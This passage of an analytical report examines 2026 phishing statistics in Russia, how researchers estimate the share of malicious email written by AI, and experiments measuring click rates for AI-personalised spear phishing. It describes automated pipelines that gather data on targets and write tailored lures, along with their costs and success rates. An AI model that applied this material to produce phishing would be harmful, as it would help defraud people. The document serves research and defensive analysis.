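Alexander Antipov (2026), in *1 086 вредоносных писем в день*, describes the F6 results in detail but does not compare them with 2025. Malicious mail peaked in April at 64% above its January level, dropped in May, and was 55% above the January level in June. Senders sent 96% of the mailings between Monday and Thursday. Nearly 70% of the themes that F6 identified involved purchasing, commercial offers, invoices or payments. Industrial companies received 21% of the malicious activity, and online commerce and retail received 14.8%.

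Two of F6's findings limit the usefulness of the advice to check where a link leads. F6 found that 69.2% of the links in malicious emails went first to an intermediate service, such as cloud storage, a link shortener or a tracking system, while the other 30.8% went straight to a harmful site or server. Genuine newsletters use tracking links too, so hovering over a link in a fake email may reveal nothing unusual. F6 also found that a link could lead to an empty or harmless page when the email was sent, with the malicious content appearing only after the first security check.

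F6 observed some campaigns that moved victims from email to phone calls with fraudulent call centres. Kaspersky, another Russian security company, described a similar sequence in its review of email threats in 2025. Fake investment mailings led people to websites that asked for their contact details, and the criminals then phoned them. This fits Senator Sheikin's warning about follow-up calls, but it doesn't show that anyone used an unsubscribe form to collect the phone numbers.

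BI.ZONE, a competitor of F6, published shares instead of totals. According to CNews' *9 из 10 почтовых угроз в первом полугодии 2026 г* (2026), phishing made up 90% of the illegitimate mail that BI.ZONE's filter caught in the first half of 2026, compared with 80.7% a year earlier. Spoofing, in which the sender uses a forged address, fell from 17.4% to 8.9%, and malicious attachments fell from 1.8% to 1%.

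Phishing's share of illegitimate emails can rise even if the number of phishing emails doesn't. Suppose the filter caught 1,000 illegitimate emails in the first half of 2025, 807 of them phishing. If it caught 807 phishing emails again in the first half of 2026, but the number of other illegitimate emails fell from 193 to 90, phishing's share would rise to 90%. The decline in spoofing's share is what wider use of sender authentication should produce, but BI.ZONE's percentages don't show whether the number of forged emails fell or other phishing grew faster.

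The figures for malicious attachments also differ widely. Such attachments accounted for 1% of illegitimate mail at BI.ZONE, while Pochta Mail reported that up to 30% of its fraudulent emails in May contained malicious archives. This may be because BI.ZONE classes emails with both deceptive text and a malicious archive as phishing, or because the May campaign largely missed its clients.

### Phishing sites and domains

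Other companies count the websites behind the messages. Solar AURA, the external threat monitoring centre of the Russian security group Solar, reported 10% more phishing sites in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the average time needed to block one fell sharply. In Ivan Ivanov's *Хорошо забытое старое* (2026), also on ComNews, the centre's development director, Alexander Vurasko, said that a couple of large automated campaigns appeared in March and April and that new ones aimed at other brands replaced them in June. Because a few automated campaigns can create many sites, a 10% change may reflect the activity of a handful of criminal groups.

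Positive Technologies, another security company, found more than 3,400 phishing domains in the third quarter, twice as many as a year earlier and 34% more than in the second quarter. CNews' *Positive Technologies выявила более 3400 новых фишинговых доменов для кражи денег* (2026) describes them as new domains. According to Kommersant's *Число фишинговых сайтов выросло вдвое* (2026), almost 90% were meant to steal accounts on popular messaging apps. Another 5%, about 170 domains, were meant to steal bank data or money. Some of these imitated a delivery service or a bank and prompted visitors to confirm an order or log in.

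The doubling therefore came mainly from domains targeting messaging accounts. A fake unsubscribe form that asked for card details would probably be counted among the 170 domains, and one that asked for a passport and phone number among the remaining few per cent. Even a tenfold rise in fake unsubscribe forms from a low base might barely have changed the total.

Positive Technologies analyst Anna Vyatkina told Ivanov that social engineering, or manipulating people instead of breaking software, played a part in almost 78% of successful attacks on individuals in the second quarter. Of those social engineering attacks, 71% used phishing sites, up from 62% in the first quarter. For attacks on organisations, that share rose from 18% to 34%. She attributed phishing's popularity partly to ready-made kits and rented infrastructure, which let criminals set up sites quickly and replace blocked ones.

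Government figures vary even more. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, blocked 2,484 phishing resources in September, according to the Moskva news agency's *Роскомнадзор заблокировал почти 2,5 тыс. фишинговых ресурсов в сентябре* (2026), and 4,721 in October, according to ComNews' *Роскомнадзор в октябре заблокировал более 4 тыс. фишинговых ресурсов* (2026). Phishing is unlikely to have nearly doubled in a month, so such counts probably depend heavily on how many sites officials process.

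### Complaints about .ru and .рф domains

The Coordination Centre for .RU/.РФ administers Russia's two national domain zones, one in Latin letters and one in Cyrillic. Through a project called Domain Patrol, specialist organisations report malicious domains to the companies that registered them. CNews' *Число обращений о злоупотреблениях в Рунете выросло почти на треть* (2026) gives the number of complaints for January to September:

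| Complaints | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 25,300 | 29,600 | +17% | 67% | 60% |
| Malicious software | 7,150 | 13,540 | +89% | 19% | 27% |
| Everything else | 5,040 | 6,390 | +27% | 13% | 13% |
| Total | 37,490 | 49,530 | +32% | 100% | 100% |

The "everything else" row is the total minus the other two rows. Phishing complaints rose by 4,300, or 17%, but total complaints rose by about 12,000, or 32%, so phishing fell from two thirds of complaints to three fifths. Malicious software accounted for more than half of the total increase. The 32% figure would therefore be misleading as a measure of growth in phishing.

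Olga Komarova, who heads anti-fraud work at ITD Group, told Shvetsova that phishing and malicious software are hard to separate as categories because one often leads to the other. A phishing email may steal data or deliver an infected file.

The Centre said that malicious software was the largest category of complaints in the first half of the year. Complaints about malicious software reached only 13,540 by the end of September, so there must have been fewer phishing complaints than that by the end of June. More than 16,000 of the 29,600 phishing complaints must therefore have arrived between July and September, which is over 5,300 a month, compared with fewer than 2,300 a month in the first half.

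If the Centre did not reclassify complaints in the meantime, phishing in the Russian zones more than doubled during the months when the unsubscribe warnings appeared. The 34% quarterly rise at Positive Technologies also suggests an increase. But the complaints cover phishing sites that people reach by any route, including text messages, messaging apps and search engines. One automated campaign with thousands of domains could account for much of the jump. Pochta Mail counted less spam and phishing email in the same quarter.

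### Whether phishing left .ru for .com

Igor Bederov, founder of the company Internet-Rozysk, gave Ivanov a different account of the Russian zones, saying that fraudsters had left .ru in large numbers for foreign domains. By his figures, .com rose from 3% of detected phishing resources in 2025 to 56% in the first half of 2026, while .ru fell from 21% to less than 1%.

The Coordination Centre reported in October that complaints about phishing on .ru had grown by 17% over nine months, which is evidence against a mass departure of fraudsters from the domain. The 1% figure is also doubtful, because if 29,600 complaints represented only 1% of phishing, the total would be around three million sites in nine months, far more than the security firms or Roskomnadzor reported.

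Bederov's figures stop in June, however, and data for the first half of the year fit his account better. If the 2025 phishing complaints were spread evenly over the year, about 16,900 came in each half. The total for the first half of 2026 was below 13,540. So phishing in the Russian zones may well have fallen by a fifth or more before it surged in the summer.

His percentages support the phrase "left .ru" less than they first appear to. The share of .com grew by 53 percentage points, but .ru lost only about 20, and the other 33 came from the remaining domain zones. The share of .ru could also shrink without any fraudster leaving it, for example if one automated campaign registered tens of thousands of .com names. He does not say in the quoted remarks whose detections he used, so the figures may describe a single company's collection. They are decent evidence that .com became much more common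 in that collection, but they give little reason to think a .ru address had become safe.

### Why the figures disagree

Suppose a fraudster imitates Lampa, the fictional lighting shop, in 100,000 emails and puts the fake unsubscribe form on 20 lookalike domains. A mail service counts the emails it catches, perhaps tens of thousands. Positive Technologies counts up to 20 domains. The Coordination Centre receives about one complaint for each reported domain, but only for those ending in .ru or .рф, so it may count five or none. If the fraudster then switches to 40 domains without sending more emails, the domain count doubles and the email count stays the same.

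This is why 14% less spam at Pochta Mail and 10% more phishing sites at Solar AURA don't contradict each other. The main 2026 figures use at least five units:

| Organisation | What it counted | Period in 2026 | Figure | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochta Mail | Malicious and spam emails blocked | January–June | Over 12 billion | Down 14% |
| Pochta Mail | Spam emails blocked | July–September | 5 billion | Spam and phishing down by a third |
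| Yandex 360 | Malicious emails blocked on arrival | January–June | Percentage only | Up 73% |
| Yandex 360 | Phishing emails | January–June | Percentage only | Up 45% |
| F6 | Malicious corporate emails | January–June | 196,000 | No comparison |
| BI.ZONE | Phishing as a share of illegitimate corporate mail | January–June | 90% | Up from 80.7% |
| Solar AURA | Phishing sites | January–June | Percentage only | Up 10% |
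| Positive Technologies | Phishing domains | July–September | Over 3,400 | Doubled |
| Coordination Centre | Phishing complaints in .ru and .рф | January–September | 29,600 | Up 17% |

Most of the rows specifically about phishing show an increase, and they come from organisations with different customers and methods, so phishing aimed at Russians probably grew in 2026. How much it grew is much less certain, because the estimates run from 10% to 100% and most of the organisations sell protection against phishing or promote their own filters. The Coordination Centre is the main exception, and its estimate of 17% is near the bottom of the range.

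### Where fake marketing emails might be hidden

Pochta Mail published the most detailed breakdown of spam. Prize draws and online casinos made up 42%, referral links 34% and fake investments 24%, according to VerKo. Fake investments had been the largest category at the start of the year, with 47%. The three current shares add up to 100%, so the breakdown must exclude some kinds of fraud, including the emails with malicious archives that were common in May. It could also exclude fake newsletters with false unsubscribe links, or Pochta Mail could have counted them under the products they pretended to advertise.

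The other breakdowns are no more useful. F6's "commercial offers" are the closest match in corporate mail, but they are business proposals to companies, and F6 grouped them by subject, not by whether they used the unsubscribe link. The fake tutoring and course offers at Pochta Mail also resemble advertising. They show that fraudsters use commercial offers as bait on a large scale, which makes the July warning more plausible. But the course offers work by tempting people, not by annoying them into unsubscribing.

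The most relevant figure comes from Yandex. CNews reported that just under half of the unwanted mail Yandex blocked or sent to spam aimed to obtain users' data. The spam folders alone received 5.7 billion emails, so well over two billion must have had this aim. A campaign could therefore reach many Russians without being noticeable in the published totals. For example, ten million emails with false unsubscribe forms would be less than half a per cent of the emails seeking data from Yandex users, and Pochta Mail blocks that many emails in less than four hours.

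In the autumn there were reports of fraudsters imitating large companies by email. On 15 October Prime reported phishing emails in Yandex's name that offered an app supposedly needed to save the recipient's data. Komarova told Shvetsova about similar emails that offered users a download of their cloud archives after a major failure at Russian cloud services. These cases confirm that fraudsters react quickly to the news, but the emails relied on the fear of losing files, and neither account mentions an unsubscribe link.

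### A campaign with details: the F6 case of August

On 5 August, six days after the Shcherbachenko interview, F6 published the kind of detail that the July warnings lacked. According to CNews' *Почтовая тревога* (2026), attackers targeting Russian industry had emailed 500 companies and organisations in July in the name of a federal agency. They demanded information, including plans of the shelters that workers use during drone attacks and missile alerts, and told recipients to send it to an email address the attackers controlled.

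F6 reported who detected the campaign, when it ran, how many organisations received the emails and which sector they belonged to. A factory's security officer could search the July mail for such a demand and ask the agency whether it was real. Other security firms could check whether their own clients received the same message, and confirm or dispute the report.

Even F6, which reported that the attackers wrote to 500 organisations, didn't say how many sent back their shelter plans, and possibly none did. F6 also sells email protection and gains from publicity about such attacks. But its claim is specific enough that one of the 500 recipients could contradict it.

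The campaign also shows that the volume of mail is a poor guide to the harm it might do. Pochta Mail blocks 500 emails in less than a second, but a single reply to this mailing could have revealed where a factory's workers take shelter. The attackers didn't need a fake website to collect the answers, so the campaign might not have appeared in a count of phishing domains.

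## How researchers estimate how much malicious email AI writes

A mail filter that blocks a fake newsletter doesn't record whether a person or a language model wrote it, so the Russian totals for 2026 can't confirm Shcherbachenko's claim that AI writes the emails. Researchers can estimate AI's share of a large collection of emails. The best-known study estimated that AI wrote about half of spam and a seventh of the emails in one type of business fraud in April 2025. Most of the emails studied went to countries where English is widely spoken.

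### What Russian specialists say AI changed

Dmitry Livshin of Cyber Business Consulting called AI the main difference in phishing in 2026 and pointed to speed, fewer errors and better personalisation. He told Shvetsova that criminals register domains in bulk, often automatically, and put up a site in minutes.

Alexei Vlasov, another IT specialist, thinks AI has changed less. According to RT, he told Gazeta.ru in September that it had not led to fundamentally different kinds of attack. Fraudsters use it to collect data about employees faster, imitate work correspondence and expand their phishing campaigns. They study a company and its projects so that a request looks like ordinary business. He recommends the established practice of confirming payments, new bank details and requests for access through a separate channel. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that teaches journalists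 digital security, similarly says in *Ask a security trainer* that AI phishing is more effective and more widespread, but that the defences remain largely the same.

Livshin and Vlasov disagree less than they seem to, because Livshin describes how good the fakes look and how quickly they appear, while Vlasov describes how the fraud works. A false unsubscribe link in an email written in perfect Russian would fit both accounts. Shcherbachenko's remark to Belousova in June that fraud schemes had become more dangerous as AI developed would also fit both.

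Livshin's argument is weakest on speed, because criminals can use ready-made kits to put up sites quickly without a language model. Lyudmila Bogatyreva of the Polilog agency told Shvetsova that fake pages are fairly easy to create and replace, and she didn't mention AI as the reason.

His claim about personalisation is easier to compare with real mail. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) sampled 6,000 emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition that collects phishing reports, and used language models to classify 3,937 of them as targeted phishing. Only 8.6% of those scored as personalised, compared with between 75% and 92% of the emails that language models wrote for the study from people's social media posts. Some of the APWG emails appear to date from before 2023, so the 8.6% may be too low for 2026, but it suggests that criminals had rarely used the personal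 details a language model could have added.

Two thirds of the sample counted as targeted, which is strange given how few of the emails were personalised. Other researchers use a much narrower definition. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that targeted phishing makes up only 0.1% of all phishing emails. A specialist's claim that phishing has become more targeted is hard to assess without knowing which definition they are using.

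Czybik and colleagues also found that AI personalisation, which almost tripled the click rate in their experiment, cost about $0.03 per email. At that price, a fraudster could personalise emails to 10,000 customers of one shop for $300. Ten million emails would cost $300,000, so someone imitating a national supermarket chain might still send everybody the same text.

Copying a company's style is probably easier than personalising an email. Vladimir Zykov, editor of the publication Runet, told RT that a model with access to a person's messages can pick out their typical expressions, sentence length, favourite words and punctuation. A private person's messages are hard to obtain, but anyone can subscribe to a shop's newsletter. Shcherbachenko's claim that fraudsters use AI to imitate companies is therefore technically plausible, but this doesn't show how often they do it.

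### Why a single email rarely reveals its author

Criminals occasionally leave direct evidence that they used AI. Security Today's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024) describes scam websites that contained leftover text from a chatbot. Such mistakes are convincing evidence, but they only reveal AI use by criminals who don't check their text before publishing it.

In other cases, an investigator has to rely on the style of the text. According to LevelBlue, a security company, AI detectors commonly examine two features, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how hard it is to predict each word from the words before it. If a language model gives the words that actually appear an average probability (geometric mean) of one in ten, the perplexity is about ten. Burstiness measures how much the sentences vary in structure and length. AI text tends to score lower on both because it is more uniform.

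Marketing emails are particularly hard for detectors to classify. A line such as "Only until Sunday: 30% off all desk lamps" is predictable whoever writes it, so a detector may mistake a human copywriter's work for AI writing. LevelBlue warns that detectors produce false positives and that one tool's result isn't proof.

Honest companies use language models too. Mimecast, which sells email security, trained a detector to estimate how much email in general is written by AI, and found an increase. Suppose Lampa, the fictional lighting shop, writes its newsletter with ChatGPT, and a fraudster copies it and replaces the unsubscribe link. A detector could correctly identify the text as AI-written even though the fraudster never used AI. Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals* quotes Asaf Cidon, a Columbia University professor who has studied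 the question, as saying that "we can only see the attack, but don't know how it was generated".

Even with a good detector, the chance that a flagged email is AI-written depends on how common AI-written email is. For example, a detector might flag 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flag 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 emails, the detector would flag 80 of those and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only 14% of the flagged emails would be AI-written. If AI wrote 4,000 of the 10,000, it would flag 3,200 of those and 300 of the human-written ones, and 91% of the flagged emails would be AI-written. To judge how far to trust the detector on Olga's email, an investigator must already know roughly how much fraudulent email AI writes.

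### How to correct for a detector's errors

Individual mistakes matter less when researchers only want the overall share of AI-written email, because they can measure how often the detector is wrong and subtract the effect. They first train the detector on examples of human and AI writing, then test it on emails from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so researchers count any that the detector flags as errors, and the share flagged is the false-positive rate. They then run the detector on later emails, month by month.

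They also need the true-positive rate, which is the share of AI-written emails that the detector catches. The flagged emails in any month are a mixture of correct and incorrect verdicts:

flagged share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

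Suppose the imaginary detector above flags 35% of one month's emails. The true share written by AI is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, or 40%. The corrected figure is higher than the raw one because, in this example, the AI-written emails the detector missed outnumber the human-written emails it wrongly flagged.

The next table shows what happens if the error rates are slightly different from what the researchers believe. All of the numbers are illustrative.

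| Flagged share | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| 35% | 3% | 80% | 42% |
| 35% | 5% | 60% | 55% |
| 6% | 5% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 6% | 3% | 80% | 3.9% |

The false-positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. Lowering that rate from 5% to 3% triples the estimate in the last two rows but hardly changes the estimate when the detector flags 35% of the mail. When AI text is common, the true-positive rate matters much more.

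The true-positive rate is harder to measure than the false-positive rate. Researchers can measure false positives on years of email from before ChatGPT, but they have no large collection of real criminals' emails that they know to be AI-written. They have to generate their own examples, and a fraudster may use a different model or edit the result. The false-positive rate can also change after 2022, for example if spammers move to new subjects or people start to write more like chatbots.

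### The Columbia and Barracuda study

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) applied this general approach to hundreds of thousands of real emails. The researchers came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, an American email security company. Barracuda supplied unwanted and malicious emails that its systems had detected between February 2022 and April 2025, so the collection began about nine months before ChatGPT was released.

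The researchers ran three detection methods and calibrated them on the emails from before ChatGPT and a varied set of emails they generated with language models. All three showed a steady increase in AI use after ChatGPT's release. Their agreement makes it less likely that the increase comes from one detector's quirks, though all three could share a weakness, such as a tendency to flag formal prose as AI-written.

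For April 2025, the researchers' most precise method gave these results:

- AI generated at least about 51% of spam.
- AI generated at least about 14% of business email compromise, a fraud that, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), typically sends a senior person such as a finance director a request to transfer money.

The researchers called these estimates conservative. A precise detector rarely flags human-written email, but it may miss a lot of AI-written email. If its false-positive rate is close to zero, the share it flags is roughly the true share written by AI multiplied by the true-positive rate. The true share therefore can't be much lower than the flagged share and may be considerably higher.

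The gap between the two figures probably reflects how the frauds work. Cidon said that business email compromise needs more careful tailoring to the victim. A spammer who sends similar advertisements to a million people benefits more from automatic writing than someone who sends one carefully researched request. The detection method may also explain part of the gap, because fraudulent business requests are often short and give a detector less text to analyze.

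Some news reports blurred the distinction between spam and serious fraud. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* applied the 51% estimate for spam to "all malicious and spam emails". A reader would conclude that AI writes half of serious fraud, when the study's estimate was 14%. The combined share is still close to 51% because spam is so much more common than serious fraud. With 120 spam emails for every case of business fraud, roughly the ratio of unwanted to malicious mail that F6 found in Russian companies, it would be 50.7%.

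### How AI changed the text

According to Barracuda, the study also found that the AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but did not sound significantly more or less urgent. Wei Hao, the lead author, told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails, not to change their strategies. These findings support what Livshin said about errors and what Vlasov said about schemes.

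TsASI, a Russian analysis centre, concluded in its report on the first quarter of 2026 that fraudsters were moving from pressuring people to gaining their trust, according to CNews. The July emails fit that description because they rely on a familiar company's name and contain no threat. But the centre looked at fraud in general, and fraudsters could have changed their approach for reasons unrelated to AI.

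Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers also use language models to produce several versions of one email. Barracuda thinks the attackers may be testing which wording gets more clicks, as legitimate marketers do. The variants alone don't show this, because a spammer might only want each copy to look different to a filter. Shein (2025) reported in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Cidon wasn't worried about AI spam as long as it remained text.

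The study's 51% is an estimate of the share of emails written by AI, which is useful for judging what arrives in a mailbox. It can't show how many criminals have adopted AI, because one spammer can use AI to reword the same message thousands of times. Suppose nine spammers each send 1,000 emails that they wrote themselves, and a tenth spammer uses AI to turn one message into 9,000 variants. AI would then have written half of the emails, although only one of the ten spammers used it.

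A detector might also flag an email that a fraudster wrote and only asked a model to correct for grammar. If an email counts as AI-written only when AI wrote most of it, flagging these emails makes the estimate too high. Detectors also miss some AI text, which lowers the estimate, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

### Whether the figures apply to Russian mail

The July emails fall between the study's two categories. They resemble spam in their advertising style and probably in how fraudsters send them out, but they are meant to steal data. The 51% is a better guide than the 14% if they are mass mailings, but the comparison with spam is weaker if they are adapted to each recipient, as Shcherbachenko said some are.

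A bigger problem is that Hao and colleagues' figures are not estimates for Russian-language mail. Russian grammar and newsletter conventions could change both of a detector's error rates, so researchers would need to recalibrate it on Russian emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Yandex and Mail.ru were filtering Russian spam long before then and could make an estimate for Russian mail if they kept enough of that spam.

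The Russian share could well be lower. Barracuda suggests that AI helps attackers whose native language differs from their victims', and a Russian-speaking fraudster who writes to Russians needs that help less. But the study's data end fifteen months before Shcherbachenko's interview. AI use was still growing then, and models have improved a great deal since, so a current figure for either language could be higher than 51%.

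A more recent Russian estimate measures AI use in attacks on the country's financial sector, rather than in malicious email specifically. According to www1.ru's *AI Goes Dark Side* (2026), the monitoring centre of the company Spikatel found that attackers used AI tools in about 16% of these attacks from January to April 2026. The total number of attacks rose 28% from a year earlier. So for every 100 attacks in early 2025 there were 128 in early 2026, about 20 with AI and 108 without. AI can't explain the whole increase, because attacks without known AI use grew by at least 7 or 8%.

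These attacks include phishing, but also fake voices and attempts to get past banks' checks. The article doesn't explain how Spikatel recognised AI. F6 told the same outlet that its specialists had mainly seen isolated cases in 2025. The rise since then may be real, but specialists who have started looking for AI will also find more of it.

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, estimates that 82% of phishing emails use AI. This is the highest widely quoted figure, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite it in *SoK*, a survey of research on AI-written phishing.

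| Source | What the figure covers | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | At least about 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | At least about 14% |
| KnowBe4, in Chen and colleagues | Phishing emails "using AI" | 2025 | 82% |
| Spikatel, in www1.ru | Attacks on Russia's financial sector | January–April 2026 | About 16% |

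Phishing is a different category from spam and business fraud, so the 82% figure doesn't directly contradict the Columbia results. "Using AI" is also a looser test than "generated by AI", since it could include an email that a person wrote and a model corrected. Hao and colleagues' figures deserve more weight because the researchers checked their detectors against mail they could safely assume was human-written.

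### What phishing emails contained in 2025 and 2026

A newer and larger study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), examines what phishing emails contain but does not estimate how many AI wrote. The researchers collected 3.8 million reported emails through the APWG between June 2025 and June 2026, and had 2.9 million left after removing exact duplicates and incomplete messages.

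The researchers used the language model GPT-5.1 to sort the emails by theme, requested action and imitated organisation. To check its sorting, two security researchers labelled 1,000 emails by hand. The model's answers matched theirs almost perfectly, but the two had dropped any label they couldn't agree on, which probably removed the hardest cases.

Promotion was the most common theme, with 616,319 emails (21.3%), followed by invoices (16.2%) and account warnings (12.9%). Across all themes, the only request in 73% of emails was to follow a link, and the sender posed as a private company in 63.5%. Fraudulent advertising is therefore common in this collection too, but Park and colleagues did not count false unsubscribe links separately.

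AI could also have inflated the promotional share, because the researchers removed exact copies of an email but kept different versions of it. If a spammer used a language model to reword one advertisement 500 times, all 500 versions would stay in the data.

Their historical comparison is a rough test of Vlasov's claim that AI created no fundamentally new schemes. They used an older public collection, the Nazario corpus, to follow two themes from 2015 to 2025. They first checked that emails from 2025 looked similar in both collections, so that differences between years were less likely to come from how the emails were collected.

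Both before and after ChatGPT appeared, between 90.2% and 98.7% of account phishing emails each year asked the victim to follow a link. Their vocabulary shifted from mailboxes and servers to photos, files and cloud storage. Invoice phishing changed more sharply. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of emails that asked victims to follow a link fell from 54.1% to 33.6%, and requests to phone or use a messaging service became the most common, at 46.9%.

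The account emails support Vlasov. The invoice emails show that fraudsters change their methods, but fake customer service numbers are not new, and the study gives no reason to credit AI for the change. The comparison covers only two themes and is weak evidence about Russia, because the organisations the emails most often imitated, such as PayPal, Apple and the US Social Security Administration, are mainly American.

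### What AI companies can see

The companies that run language models can have better evidence of authorship than anyone who studies the finished emails. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a fake newsletter, the company may have a record of the request and the account that made it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have published reports on criminal uses of AI.

The evidence can vary a lot, as one Microsoft case shows. In September 2025, Microsoft reported on a phishing campaign against American organisations that it had detected on 18 August, according to a summary by Sublime Security, which sells email protection. The attackers wanted login details and had apparently used a language model to write code hidden in an attached image file.

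Microsoft analysed the code with its own AI product, Security Copilot, which found features typical of a language model's work, such as overly descriptive names and an unnecessarily elaborate structure. Like a text detector's verdict, this is an inference from style rather than an identification from a customer's account, although several unusual features of the code pointed the same way. The evidence concerned the attachment, not the wording of the email, so the case is not an example of an AI-written marketing email.

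Records of a fraudster's requests would be much stronger evidence, but they still couldn't show how common the practice is. Each AI company sees only the use of its own services, and the number of accounts it finds depends on how hard it looks. Anyone can also download a language model and run it on their own computer, which leaves no record with any AI company.

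## Experiments on whether AI-written phishing deceives people

Researchers test whether AI makes phishing more effective by sending harmless imitations to real people and counting how many click. The share of spam written by AI doesn't show how many people it deceives. In these trials, AI-written emails have generally done no better than competent emails written by people. Adding facts about the recipient has raised click rates more clearly than using AI has. None of the trials used an unsubscribe link that led to a data form, so the results apply only indirectly to the July emails.

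### How a trial works

Researchers recruit or select people and randomly assign them to receive different emails, such as a generic one, one written by AI or one written by a phishing specialist. Each recipient gets a unique link, so the researchers can see who clicked. The link leads to a page that explains the experiment. Most trials measure the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. A few also track who enters data on the linked page, which gives the submission rate.

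Random assignment matters because some people click more readily than others. If most of the IT staff ended up in the group that received AI-written emails, those emails would seem less persuasive than they are.

The trials have to deceive people a little, because volunteers who expect a phishing email will look out for it. Researchers usually ask for consent to a vaguely described study and afterwards explain what they withheld. Other trials are part of an organisation's phishing training, with the employer's approval but without individual consent.

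*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* had 70 people rate emails rather than testing its personalised emails on the people they targeted, citing substantial ethical concerns. The raters found the AI-written emails less suspicious than both real targeted phishing and harmless emails. But someone rating an email for a study probably reads it more carefully than someone clearing an inbox, and has nothing to lose by trusting it.

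### The 2024 experiment with 101 people

The best-known trial is by Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, and his co-authors. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and didn't mention phishing. They then assigned them at random to four groups:

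| Group | Who wrote the email | What the writer knew about the recipient | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The researchers, adapting real spam | Had a connection with a university | 12% |
| Expert | Human specialists | Was probably a student or researcher | 54% |
| Automated AI | A language model | Interests, projects and colleagues, from an automatic web search | 54% |
| AI with human checks | A language model, with some human corrections | The same | 56% |

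The automated system found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and cost about four cents per email. The researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, which took an average of 34 minutes per target.

Each group had only about 25 members, so the percentages represent three clicks in the generic group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. The true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be from 35% to 71%. The results are enough to show that the automated emails drew more clicks than this particular generic email, but not that AI matches human experts. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some may never have seen their email.

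*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the experiment and reports the same click rates. Although it was published in 2026, the emails it tested came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

The 42-point gap between the generic and automated emails doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the generic email also lacked personal details and a specialist's choice of topic. The researchers made the generic email by toning down real spam until mail programs accepted it. Everyone in the expert group received the same invitation to join a research project. It was written without AI and contained little personal information, yet it did as well as the individually tailored AI emails.

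A well-chosen topic may therefore explain much of the gap. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes a trial from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent eight kinds of fake phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. The average click rate was 13.3%, but the rate for an email that threatened the students' course registration was 37.3%.

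Personal details probably helped too. When Heiding's team asked participants to explain their decisions, about 40% of those who answered in the two AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the email. About 20% said so in the expert group, and nobody did in the generic group.

### Separating AI from personal details

Czybik and colleagues ran a better experiment, which varied the writer and the personal details independently. They sent 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany generic or personalised emails written by either a person or a language model.

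For the generic emails, AI made no detectable difference to the click rate, which was 3.7% for the AI-written email and 4.1% for the human-written one. With more than 1,700 delivered emails of each kind, any real advantage for AI was probably smaller than one percentage point. However, the human-written email was a fake password reset and the AI-written one invited staff to a survey, so the difference in topic could have hidden an advantage or a disadvantage in the AI's writing.

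Personalised emails did better, with a click rate of 10.0% for those written by AI and 24.2% for those written by a person. The human writer was a senior researcher with phishing expertise who spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. The AI took about 45 seconds per email.

The claim that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate is too generous. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, so they could never have received a personalised one, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For example, more of their accounts may have been inactive. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information. The table covers only employees with public information and counts only delivered emails:

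| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, AI-written | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Personalised, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 5.9%, which AI personalisation raised by a factor of about 1.8. Compared with the generic AI email alone, the factor is only 1.5, and with 18 clicks in that row, the difference could be due to chance. Personalisation probably increases clicks, but the increase in these figures is closer to a doubling than a tripling.

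Public summaries give other factors. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the authors work, gives 2.4 in its press release *AI Goes Phishing*, while the paper gives 2.74. The 2.74 figure matches the paper's totals for all personalised emails, including the very successful ones that a person wrote.

The click rates may be lower than they would be in ordinary life. The university had announced the phishing exercise a week earlier and sent out training material, and the researchers used fairly small models run on local hardware. On the other hand, the university's spam filter let every test email through, an advantage real fraudsters don't have.

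### Other trials with little or no AI advantage

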